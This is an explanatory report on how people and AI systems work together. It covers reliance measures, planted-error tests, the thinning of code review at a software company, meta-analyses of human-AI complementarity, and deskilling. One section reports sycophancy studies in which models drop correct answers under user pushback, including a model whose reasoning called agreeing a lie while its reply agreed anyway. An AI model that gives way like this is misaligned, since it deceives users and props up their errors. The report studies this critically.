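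The extra rating helped every group, but it helped people less if they saw the AI's reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for those who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw the long version. With the extra rating, people agreed with the AI about 81–82% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 77.3% if they did not. Seeing the reasoning reduced the gain by only two or three points, and people mostly did use what they knew. But the reduction occurred even though they knew what the AI was missing and had already made their own decision. These were online workers doing an invented task, and experienced recruiters might rely on their own knowledge more or less than the participants did.

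### When the assistant gives way

An AI system can also abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Developers partly create this tendency through training. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long current models maintain a correct position when a user keeps disagreeing. It used 100 questions, each containing a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. A second AI played a user who firmly believed the assumption and made a new argument each time the model disagreed. The conversation ended when the model asserted the false claim as its own view, or after 25 turns.

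| Model | Wrong from the start | Gave way or wrong within 5 turns | Gave way or wrong within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the five-turn column is closer to ordinary use. The models gave way less often on a second set of questions, based on stereotypes, with rates of 20% to 62% within 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored all the replies, which may have affected its own result. A human checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 88.

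The models often gave way even though their reasoning still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues found this in 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed in which a model gave way and they could read its reasoning. In one conversation about the traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro called agreeing a lie in its reasoning and planned to add a correcting note, but left the note out of its reply. A user who sees only the reply cannot tell that the model agreed because she persisted.

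An assistant that changes its answer may be giving way to the user or correcting a real mistake, and counting changes does not distinguish the two. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined this with about 760,000 controlled replays of short exchanges across eleven models. On arithmetic questions, one model reworked the problem when challenged and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any calculation.

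The wording of the challenge also had a large effect. Huang and Zhang gave the models 240 short moral stories and compared users who stated the opposite verdict with users who questioned the answer without offering one. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than after no challenge, but only 5 points more often after a mild question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the question added 22. Models also changed their verdicts far more often when they had been uncertain at first. A stated opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by about 26 points overall, but by 92 points on the ten stories where its answers were most divided. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a moral story may have no agreed answer and a user's view is one more thing to consider.

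Audits for other signs of sycophancy can give a more favourable picture. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 in Anthropic's own audit, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower means less sycophantic. That audit measured unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model could score well on it and still give way to a user who argued for long enough.

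A sycophantic assistant leaves the person's judgement in place but stops being a useful check on it. If the officer insists on a cost figure that is wrong by a factor of ten, a good assistant keeps pointing this out. If the assistant agrees with her instead, she still has the wrong figure, and now has what looks like a second opinion supporting it.

### When people reject good advice

Researchers studied the opposite problem in automated advice well before chatbots. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and introduced the term algorithm aversion. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* describes the result as a tendency to avoid AI advice even though it is generally better. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people generally preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person, a tendency they called algorithm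 appreciation. People who did resist may have done so because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. Shaw and Nave's third experiment partly tests this, because people who received feedback could see the assistant's errors straight away. They did not turn against it in general, since those who consulted it followed its correct answers more often than people without feedback did. But they were also paid for accuracy, so feedback alone might have had a different effect.

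People who opened the chat rejected the assistant's correct answers 7% of the time in the first experiment, and about 20% and 12% of the time in the ordinary conditions of the second and third. In each case they accepted wrong answers much more often. In the second experiment, 170 people opened the chat once or never, and those without a time limit got about half of their questions right. Regular users got 80.0% right when the assistant was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong, which also averages about half. People lost nothing by ignoring an assistant this unreliable, so they were not under-relying on it.

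Chen and colleagues found a clearer case of slight under-reliance. In the first half of their experiment, participants had the same information as the AI and were less accurate than it was, yet those who were not shown its reasoning rejected 11.3% of its recommendations. Showing the reasoning made participants agree with the AI slightly more often and modestly improved their accuracy. In the second half, when participants also had knowledge of their own, the same display made them neglect that knowledge.

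Telling people to be suspicious is therefore a poor general remedy. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and lowered its quality partway through. Asking participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### A test with planted errors

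A manager can find out whether the people or the AI on a team defer more often by planting errors in the work of each and counting how often the other corrects them. The test needs past cases whose right answers are well established, and it should be run separately from live work so that no planted error reaches a client.

1. Each person answers every case alone and writes the answer down. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they gave way to the AI or already agreed with it.
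2. In some cases, the organiser changes the AI's advice so that it is wrong. The errors should vary, with some that a careful colleague would catch at once and others that need specialist knowledge.
3. In other cases, the person receives a briefing note with a false fact in it and works with the normal assistant. If the assistant objects, the person defends the note as they would in ordinary work.
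4. In the remaining cases the organiser plants nothing, so that people can't assume that all the advice is wrong.
5. Someone who knows the right answers compares the first answers with the final ones.

What to count depends on who was right at the start:

| | The AI starts out right | The AI starts out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person starts out right** | How often the pair still ends up with a wrong answer | How often the person drops the right answer, and how often they correct the AI |
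| **The person starts out wrong** | How often the AI drops the right answer, and how often the person rejects its correction | How often either of them notices the error |

Suppose a team has 20 cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, and the wrong answer survived in 12 of them. In another 20 cases, the person was wrong and the AI was right. The AI gave in to the person in 4 of these, and the person rejected its correction in 3. The AI's errors survived 60% of the time and the person's 35% of the time, so people in this team give way more often than the AI does. The 4 cases in which the AI gave in point to sycophancy, and the 3 rejected corrections point to under-reliance, which needs a different remedy. With only 20 cases of each kind, these rates are rough, and the true figure behind the 60% could be from about 40% to 80%.

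The organiser can easily test the assistant more thoroughly, because this takes no staff time. They can put the same case to it many times and challenge its answer in several fixed wordings, some stating a rival answer and others only expressing doubt. Huang and Zhang's results show that a single wording could make an assistant look much firmer or weaker than it is. Some of the challenges should be to wrong answers, which the assistant ought to change. In a few runs, the organiser should ask it to answer again without any challenge, because some models change their answers anyway.

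## Checking whether human review is real

Planted errors show how people behave in a test. In daily work, the usual safeguard is that someone reviews the AI's output and signs it off, as the policy officer did when she read the memo on option A and sent it up under her own name. Her department can truthfully say that a person approved the memo, but this would be true whether she spent an hour on the argument or two minutes on the typing errors.

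### From producing work to checking it

When an assistant writes the first version, most of the person's job becomes checking. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should shift towards specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. They add that this shift appears in experiments but so far barely appears in labour-market data.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 times they had used it. For each, they said whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had made activities such as analysing a problem or evaluating an answer easier or harder.

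They reported critical thinking on 555 of the occasions (59%). They were less likely to report it when confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when confident in their own ability. They felt that the AI saved them effort overall, but it also shifted their effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers to their needs.

People most often checked AI output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran (125 people), or against outside sources (114). Only 23 people mentioned checking the sources the AI cited. Only 6 described working out their own goal before opening the tool, though someone without a clear goal has little to judge a draft against. People answered in their own words, so these counts may partly reflect what came to mind.

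The survey relies on self-reports, and people may misremember how hard they thought. It also cannot show that confidence in the AI caused people to think less, because they may have been confident since the task was easy, in which case thinking less was sensible. Lee and colleagues did not measure the quality of the resulting work, and they point out that someone who uses an answer unedited may have judged it carefully first.

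Participants also gave reasons for not thinking critically. Some did not realise they needed to, some lacked time or did not see it as part of their job, and others could not improve an answer in an unfamiliar field. Any of these reasons could apply to someone whose formal role is to approve the work.

### Why a person in charge may decide little

The policy officer has the authority to reject the memo, but to use it she needs grounds for doubt and time to look for them. She also needs some reason to think the search is worthwhile, and she has less reason to think so when the assistant is more reliable.

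Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model of this problem in which a reviewer weighs the effort of checking against the chance that the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks only when that chance is above 10%, and checking always reveals the right answer. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the reviewer checks every case and makes no mistakes. If it is right 95% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and gets 5% of cases wrong. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the reviewer follows the same reasonable rule both times. Real checking is less reliable, but Dell'Acqua assumes it is perfect for simplicity and argues that the conflict between AI quality and human effort would remain without that assumption.

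Dell'Acqua then ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. The recruiters had to pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included each person's maths results, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked with a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. They knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

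Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate judged candidates less accurately than those given one that was 75% accurate. They also spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. Experienced recruiters drove these effects.

This does not mean that employers should buy worse AI, because a recruiter who accepted everything the better AI recommended would have been right about 85% of the time. So either the recruiters with the weaker AI did better than 85%, or those with the better AI did worse than they would have by never checking. In the second case, the firm would get the best results by letting the better AI decide alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether the human-AI pair does better when the human is "asleep". Collins also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality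 AI became less skilled in their own judgement. The experiment cannot support that claim, because it lasted about an hour and measured effort and accuracy only while people had the AI.

The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, still presents the experiment as foundational. Later research has found related problems with generative AI. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes another 2026 paper in which knowledge workers with AI were more likely to give wrong solutions to a task beyond the system's abilities. Like the experiments on cognitive surrender, that study shows that people fail to catch errors, but it does not test whether people check less when the AI is more reliable.

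### When output outgrows review capacity

Even a conscientious reviewer can read only a limited amount in a day. Suppose a reviewer carefully reads 800 lines of code a day, with one defect per 100 lines, and catches 60% of the defects. On average, 3.2 of the day's 8 defects escape. An AI then doubles the amount of code, and the reviewer has to hurry and catches only 40%. The numbers here and in the variations below are invented.

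| | Lines per day | Defects | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 800 | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Output doubles, reviewer still catches 60% | 1,600 | 16 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Output doubles, reviewer catches 40% | 1,600 | 16 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| As above, but one defect per 300 lines | 1,600 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Escaped defects triple, from 3.2 to 9.6. Doubling the output alone would double them, and the lower catch rate multiplies them by a further 1.5. Only the assumed fall in the catch rate makes each line less safe. If the reviewer still caught 60% of defects, more would escape because there was more code, but each line would be as safe as before.

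The share of defects caught would fall to 40% if the reviewer read 800 lines as carefully as before and skimmed the other 800, catching a fifth of the defects there. The reviewer would still catch more defects each day (6.4 instead of 4.8), so a manager who counted only the defects caught would think that review had improved. To make up for the hurried review, the AI's code would need to have only a third as many defects per line, as the last row shows.

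### What happened at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

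By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI probably caused only part of that rise, since the researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied the rate by 1.46. The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

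| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had read the extra changes just as closely, they would probably have commented on more pull requests, unless the code had improved or the automated reviewers had already caught the problems.

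Reviewers showed no sign of being especially lenient with AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments. Human review seems to have declined because of the total volume of changes. Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes that received a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. In 2026 the figure was about 73 hours, after a peak of 114. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through that kind of review.

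### What flat revert rates can show

The usual signs of poor quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If weaker review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would have had to undo them.

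However, revert rates miss faults that nobody has found yet, faults that engineers fix with a further change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code.

The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays flat. If 2% of changes need undoing, engineers have 20 to deal with out of 1,000 changes and 62 out of 3,100. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because the company had begun to approve some changes automatically.

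This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its results may not be typical. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, although the 180% includes them. The results for interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, are easier to compare. These agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

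Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. Their estimates imply that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at those stages. But they could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, so they cannot say whether reviewers were holding back bad code or whether good code was waiting in a queue. Both sets of results fit a shortage of human attention, which an organisation can handle by letting work wait, as may have happened with many of the GitHub projects, or by checking less of it, as the software company did.

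### Measures of real review

He et al. recommend that organisations set targets for how much work people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go through without human approval. Approvals are easy to count, but judging how thorough the reviews were takes several measures, because each can mislead when used alone.

The simplest check is to measure how long a reviewer spends on each item. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word memo takes 12 minutes to read, so someone who approves it after two minutes has not read it all. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have left the document open while doing something else. At the software company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but that includes waiting as well as reading. To get around this problem, Dell'Acqua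 hid parts of each application behind buttons and recorded which ones recruiters clicked. An organisation could similarly record whether reviewers open the documents that a draft relies on.

The share of items that reviewers change in substance, not just in wording, shows whether review affects the result. Interpreting that share requires an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, the chance that 100 drafts in a row contain none is below 1%, so a reviewer who approves 100 without a substantive change has almost certainly missed a serious error. But reviewers can also change too much. For the recruiters with a perfect AI, every departure from its advice was a mistake, and the experienced recruiters' independence, which had helped with the weaker AI, made their results worse. A target for changes would also encourage unnecessary ones.

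Planted errors can also measure a reviewer's catch rate in live work, as long as the organiser holds back the affected drafts until every planted error has been removed. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and also 30 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot, those 30 are roughly 60% of the total, so the reviewer missed about 20 of some 50 real errors. This estimate of missed errors is rough, and it will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Repeating the test in a quiet week and a busy one also shows whether the catch rate falls as the workload rises. A low catch rate in both weeks may mean that the reviewer has lost the skill needed to review, which calls for a different test.

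The last measure is whether reviewers can explain a decision without the tool. Each month, a manager can pick a few recently approved items at random and ask the reviewer about them with the draft and the assistant closed. The policy officer should be able to give the main reason for option A, the best case for option B, and a fact that would have changed her mind. A good speaker can invent reasons afterwards, so the manager should also ask about something that only a careful check would reveal, such as where the main cost figure came from.

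In the same conversation, the manager can ask when she last rejected a draft and what happened next, to find out whether she could have stopped the memo. If the deadline leaves no time for another version, or her director would send the memo anyway, she has no real control over the result, however carefully she reads.

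## Measuring whether the pair beats either partner alone

A reviewer who reads every draft closely and can reject it can still make the work worse, because she may reject more good drafts than bad ones. To find out, a manager has to compare the pair's results with what the reviewer and the AI would each have achieved alone.

Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Testing for it requires scoring the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same cases. The cases need well-established right answers. For open-ended work such as reports, judges can instead rate the results without knowing who produced them.

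### Why beating the person alone is too weak a test

Suppose a grants officer and an AI each judge whether 100 applications meet a scheme's rules. Both are right in 60 cases, only the officer in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. Working alone, the officer scores 70 and the AI scores 80. Every answer is yes or no, so they disagree only in the 30 cases where exactly one is right. The pair's score depends on how the officer settles those 30.

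| What the officer does when they disagree | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 70 |
| Follows the AI in 90% of all disagreements | 79 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Follows the AI in 90% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong | 85 |
| Always picks the right answer | 90 |

If an officer scores 70 alone and the AI scores 80 alone, she can gain ten points by accepting every recommendation. A manager who compared only her scores with and without the AI would report a success, although the officer contributed nothing to the result.

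Following the AI in 90% of disagreements gives a score of 79, because the officer gains 18 of the 20 cases that only the AI got right and keeps 1 of the 10 that only she got right. If she follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong, her score will be between 70 and 80. To beat the AI, she has to recognise some of its mistakes. In the fourth row, she still gains 18 cases from the AI but keeps 7 of her own, which gives a score of 85.

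*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points out that comparing the pair with the person alone is useful for work in which legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. The AI's own score is still worth knowing in such work, because it shows how much accuracy the organisation gives up by keeping a person in charge.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

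Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined two measures of how well people settle disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

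In the grants example, the pair's score is 60, plus 20 times relative AI reliance, plus 10 times relative self-reliance. The officer who scores 85 has values of 90% and 70%, while the one who scores 79 has 90% and 10%. When the two measures add up to 100%, as the second officer's do, the person follows wrong advice at the same rate as right advice. The further the sum rises above 100%, the better the person is at telling right advice from wrong.

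Both measures require people to record an answer before seeing the AI's, as in the test with planted errors. Committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, so the results may not apply to work in which people see the AI's draft first.

Simpler measures of teamwork, such as how often a person agrees with the AI, can favour the worse result. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports an agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The officer who scores 79 agrees with the AI in 97% of cases and switches in 90% of disagreements, while the officer who scores 85 agrees in 91% and switches in 70%.

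Each reliance measure can also mislead on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's advice. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues read as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%. People therefore followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they mostly rejected both.

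When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, and relative self-reliance barely changed. Neither group reliably beat its own unaided accuracy of about 55%. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher with explanations that used examples than with explanations that highlighted features of the case, but relative self-reliance was lower. An organisation that tracked only relative AI reliance would have missed the lower self-reliance.

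People can pick out an AI's mistakes only if the mistakes follow a pattern they can learn or see. For example, an AI might often misread applications from charities with several branches, and the officer could learn to check those. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if the AI's errors are random, the most accurate policy is to always follow whichever partner is better on average.

### The record up to 2023

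The largest early synthesis is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so results from different tasks could be compared.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
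| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Pair against the better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 (not reliably above zero) |
| Pair against the better of the two, human stronger | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better of the two, AI stronger | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average the pair scored lower than the better of the two working alone. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor way to predict how any particular team will do.

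In decision tasks people chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was reliable, but only 34 of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain in those tasks could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation has more parts to divide between the partners, since a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine detail. Li and colleagues found a similar case in their story chains, where stories that people only reviewed scored higher for creativity than either the all-AI or the all-human ones.

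The largest contrast was between experiments in which the human was stronger and those in which the AI was. One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows it clearly, because the researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

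Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended heavily on that person's judgement of when to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

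Most of the AI systems covered by *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* were simple classifiers that predate today's models, so the paper is good evidence about how people handle advice but weak evidence about what a person and a current assistant can achieve together.

### Right and wrong overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show mathematically in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a pair beats a stronger AI only if the person's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones, provided the person never departs from an answthat both gave. The officer who scored 85 overrode the AI rightly 7 times and wrongly twice, a net gain of 5 on the AI's score of 80. The officer who scored 79 overrode it rightly once and wrongly twice.

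If overrides were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 7 right and 2 wrong would still occur about 18% of the time, so a manager should not conclude much from 100 cases. With the same pattern over 200 cases, a split at least as uneven as 14 right and 4 wrong would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

Campagner and colleagues applied their analysis to seven sets of clinical results. In each, doctors or other clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then decided. The counts they published also give the two reliance measures:

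| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk on video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflamed bowel tissue | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
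| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The pair beat both partners in the last three tasks, where the clinicians were slightly stronger than the AI, and did worse than the AI in the other four. This pattern matches the 2024 meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation, that clinicians in the four failures lost accuracy mainly by trusting the AI too little. They kept 85% to 91% of their right answers but accepted only 16% to 41% of the AI's valid corrections. On the knee scans, they rightly overrode the AI 202 times, wrongly overrode it 238 times, and wrongly followed it only 21 times. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 radiology study with a similar result, in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists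 gave them too little weight.

In the experiments on cognitive surrender, by contrast, people usually adopted the assistant's wrong answers. They were solving unfamiliar puzzles and could ask the assistant before committing to an answer, whereas the clinicians were judging cases in their own field and had already given a diagnosis. Either difference could matter, so an organisation cannot assume it knows which error its staff will make.

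### Results with generative AI

Some evidence on language models is consistent with this. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that compared only the two groups of physicians would have concluded that the model had little to offer.

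In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their 2024 meta-analysis with an update limited to generative AI. The update, published in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. On average, pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations above the human alone and 0.35 below the better partner alone.

The estimated loss is larger than the 0.23 in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, and the new estimate shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The result is therefore not good evidence that collaboration has got worse, though it does suggest that fluent, general-purpose systems have not solved the problem.

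Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Most researchers have therefore tested whether generative AI helps people without testing whether people improve on the AI's performance. The studies that included the AI's score may differ from the rest in other ways.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second AI, from a different developer, found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30 papers. But different AI systems can miss the same errors, and an error in an early search would affect every later stage. The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many probably tested models older than those now in use.

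Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. The new result is more encouraging, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways. They also found that the AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks. This may partly explain why creation tasks showed better results in 2024.

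The findings on explanations are less consistent. In the update, pairs gained more over the human alone when the AI explained itself, which the earlier analysis had not found. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, and explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

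### As the AI's lead grows

Suppose the grants team replaces its AI with one that is right in 95 of the 100 cases. The officer still scores 70 alone. Both are right in 68 cases, only the officer in 2, only the AI in 27, and neither in 3. If she settles disagreements as well as the officer who scored 85 with the old AI, accepting 90% of right corrections and keeping 70% of her own right answers, the pair scores 93.7 on average. That is 1.3 points below the new AI alone, although the same skill at settling disagreements put the pair five points above the old AI.

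If the officer always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's, the pair would score 97, so she can add at most two points to the AI's score. Even if she caught every mistake that only she could catch, rejecting two of the AI's 27 valid corrections would cancel the gain.

Her disagreement has also become weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. She was right in 10 of the 30 cases where she disagreed with the old AI, but she is right in only 2 of 29 with the new one. She now needs a specific reason to override it, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a letter from the applicant that the AI never received, rather than a general feeling that the answer looks odd.

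A person who scores lower than the AI on average may still be better at some tasks. The officer might be worse than the AI at checking budgets but better at judging whether a village hall project is realistic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends establishing, for each task, which partner has shown more competence and which has information the other lacks. The grants team would therefore score each type of application separately. It also needs to retest the officer regularly, since her score of 70 may fall if she rarely judges applications herself.

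If the AI is more accurate than the officer on every type of case and her overrides introduce more errors than they correct, giving her the final say on eligibility makes those decisions less accurate. Her department may still want her to hear appeals or take responsibility for the decisions, but it should not claim that her review improves accuracy.

### What accuracy scores leave out

An accuracy score counts every mistake equally. Suppose that wrongly overriding the AI delays a sound application and costs £500, while paying a fraudulent one costs £50,000. One override that stops a fraud then saves as much as 100 unnecessary delays cost. With the new AI, the officer's overrides could lower the accuracy score and still save the council a lot of money. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the expected cost of each kind of error. Evaluators should set those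 costs before the test, so that nobody can choose them afterwards to justify an override.

Credit is harder to assign when the officer has context that the AI lacks. If she overrides the AI because she knows that an applicant has closed, her override counts as correct, but the score does not show why. Running the AI again with that information would show whether the pair needed her to check the decision or only to supply a fact. Supplying the fact is still a contribution, but she could do it before the AI answers. However, some knowledge is difficult to write down, and she may not realise that a detail matters until she sees the AI's mistake.

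Accuracy tests also begin after somebody has decided what counts as a right answer. Margondai and colleagues distinguish two skills that people often lump together as judgement: setting goals and verifying output. The grants test measures only how well the officer verifies, because whoever wrote the scheme's rules had already decided whom the money should help. J.C.R. Licklider, an early computing researcher, proposed a similar division of labour in 1960. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), people would set the goals and criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for decisions.

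The policy officer's memo has no answer key. Option A may cost less while option B reaches more poor households, and the choice depends on how much the council cares about each goal. A manager can check the memo's cost figures for accuracy, but has to ask the officer and the council whether the memo gives the right weight to cost and reach.

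## Testing whether people have lost skills

The grants officer scored 70 out of 100 when she judged applications alone. Suppose she then works with the new AI for a year, rarely decides a case without it, and scores 64 on another 100 applications with the AI switched off. She may have lost some skill, but the second batch may also have been harder, the scheme's rules may have become more complicated, or she may have been unlucky. A test for deskilling has to separate these explanations.

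### What a sound test needs

The test has five parts:

1. **An unaided baseline.** Each person does a set of cases alone before the AI arrives. Without it, nobody can tell a lost skill from one the person never had.
2. **A period with the AI.** It should last long enough for practice to lapse. The organiser records how much people rely on the AI, because someone who ignores it keeps practising.
3. **An unaided retest.** The same people do new cases alone, and the organiser scores them in the same way as before.
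4. **A comparison group.** Similar people do the same work over the same period without the AI, and take both tests. Ideally, chance decides who gets the AI.
5. **A similar mix of cases.** If the retest has more difficult cases than the baseline, scores will fall even if nobody's skill has changed.

The comparison group shows how much scores would have changed without the AI. Suppose the average score falls from 70 to 62 among officers who use the AI, and from 71 to 68 among similar officers who don't. The AI then probably accounts for about five of the eight points, and the other three come from something that affected everyone, such as a confusing new application form.

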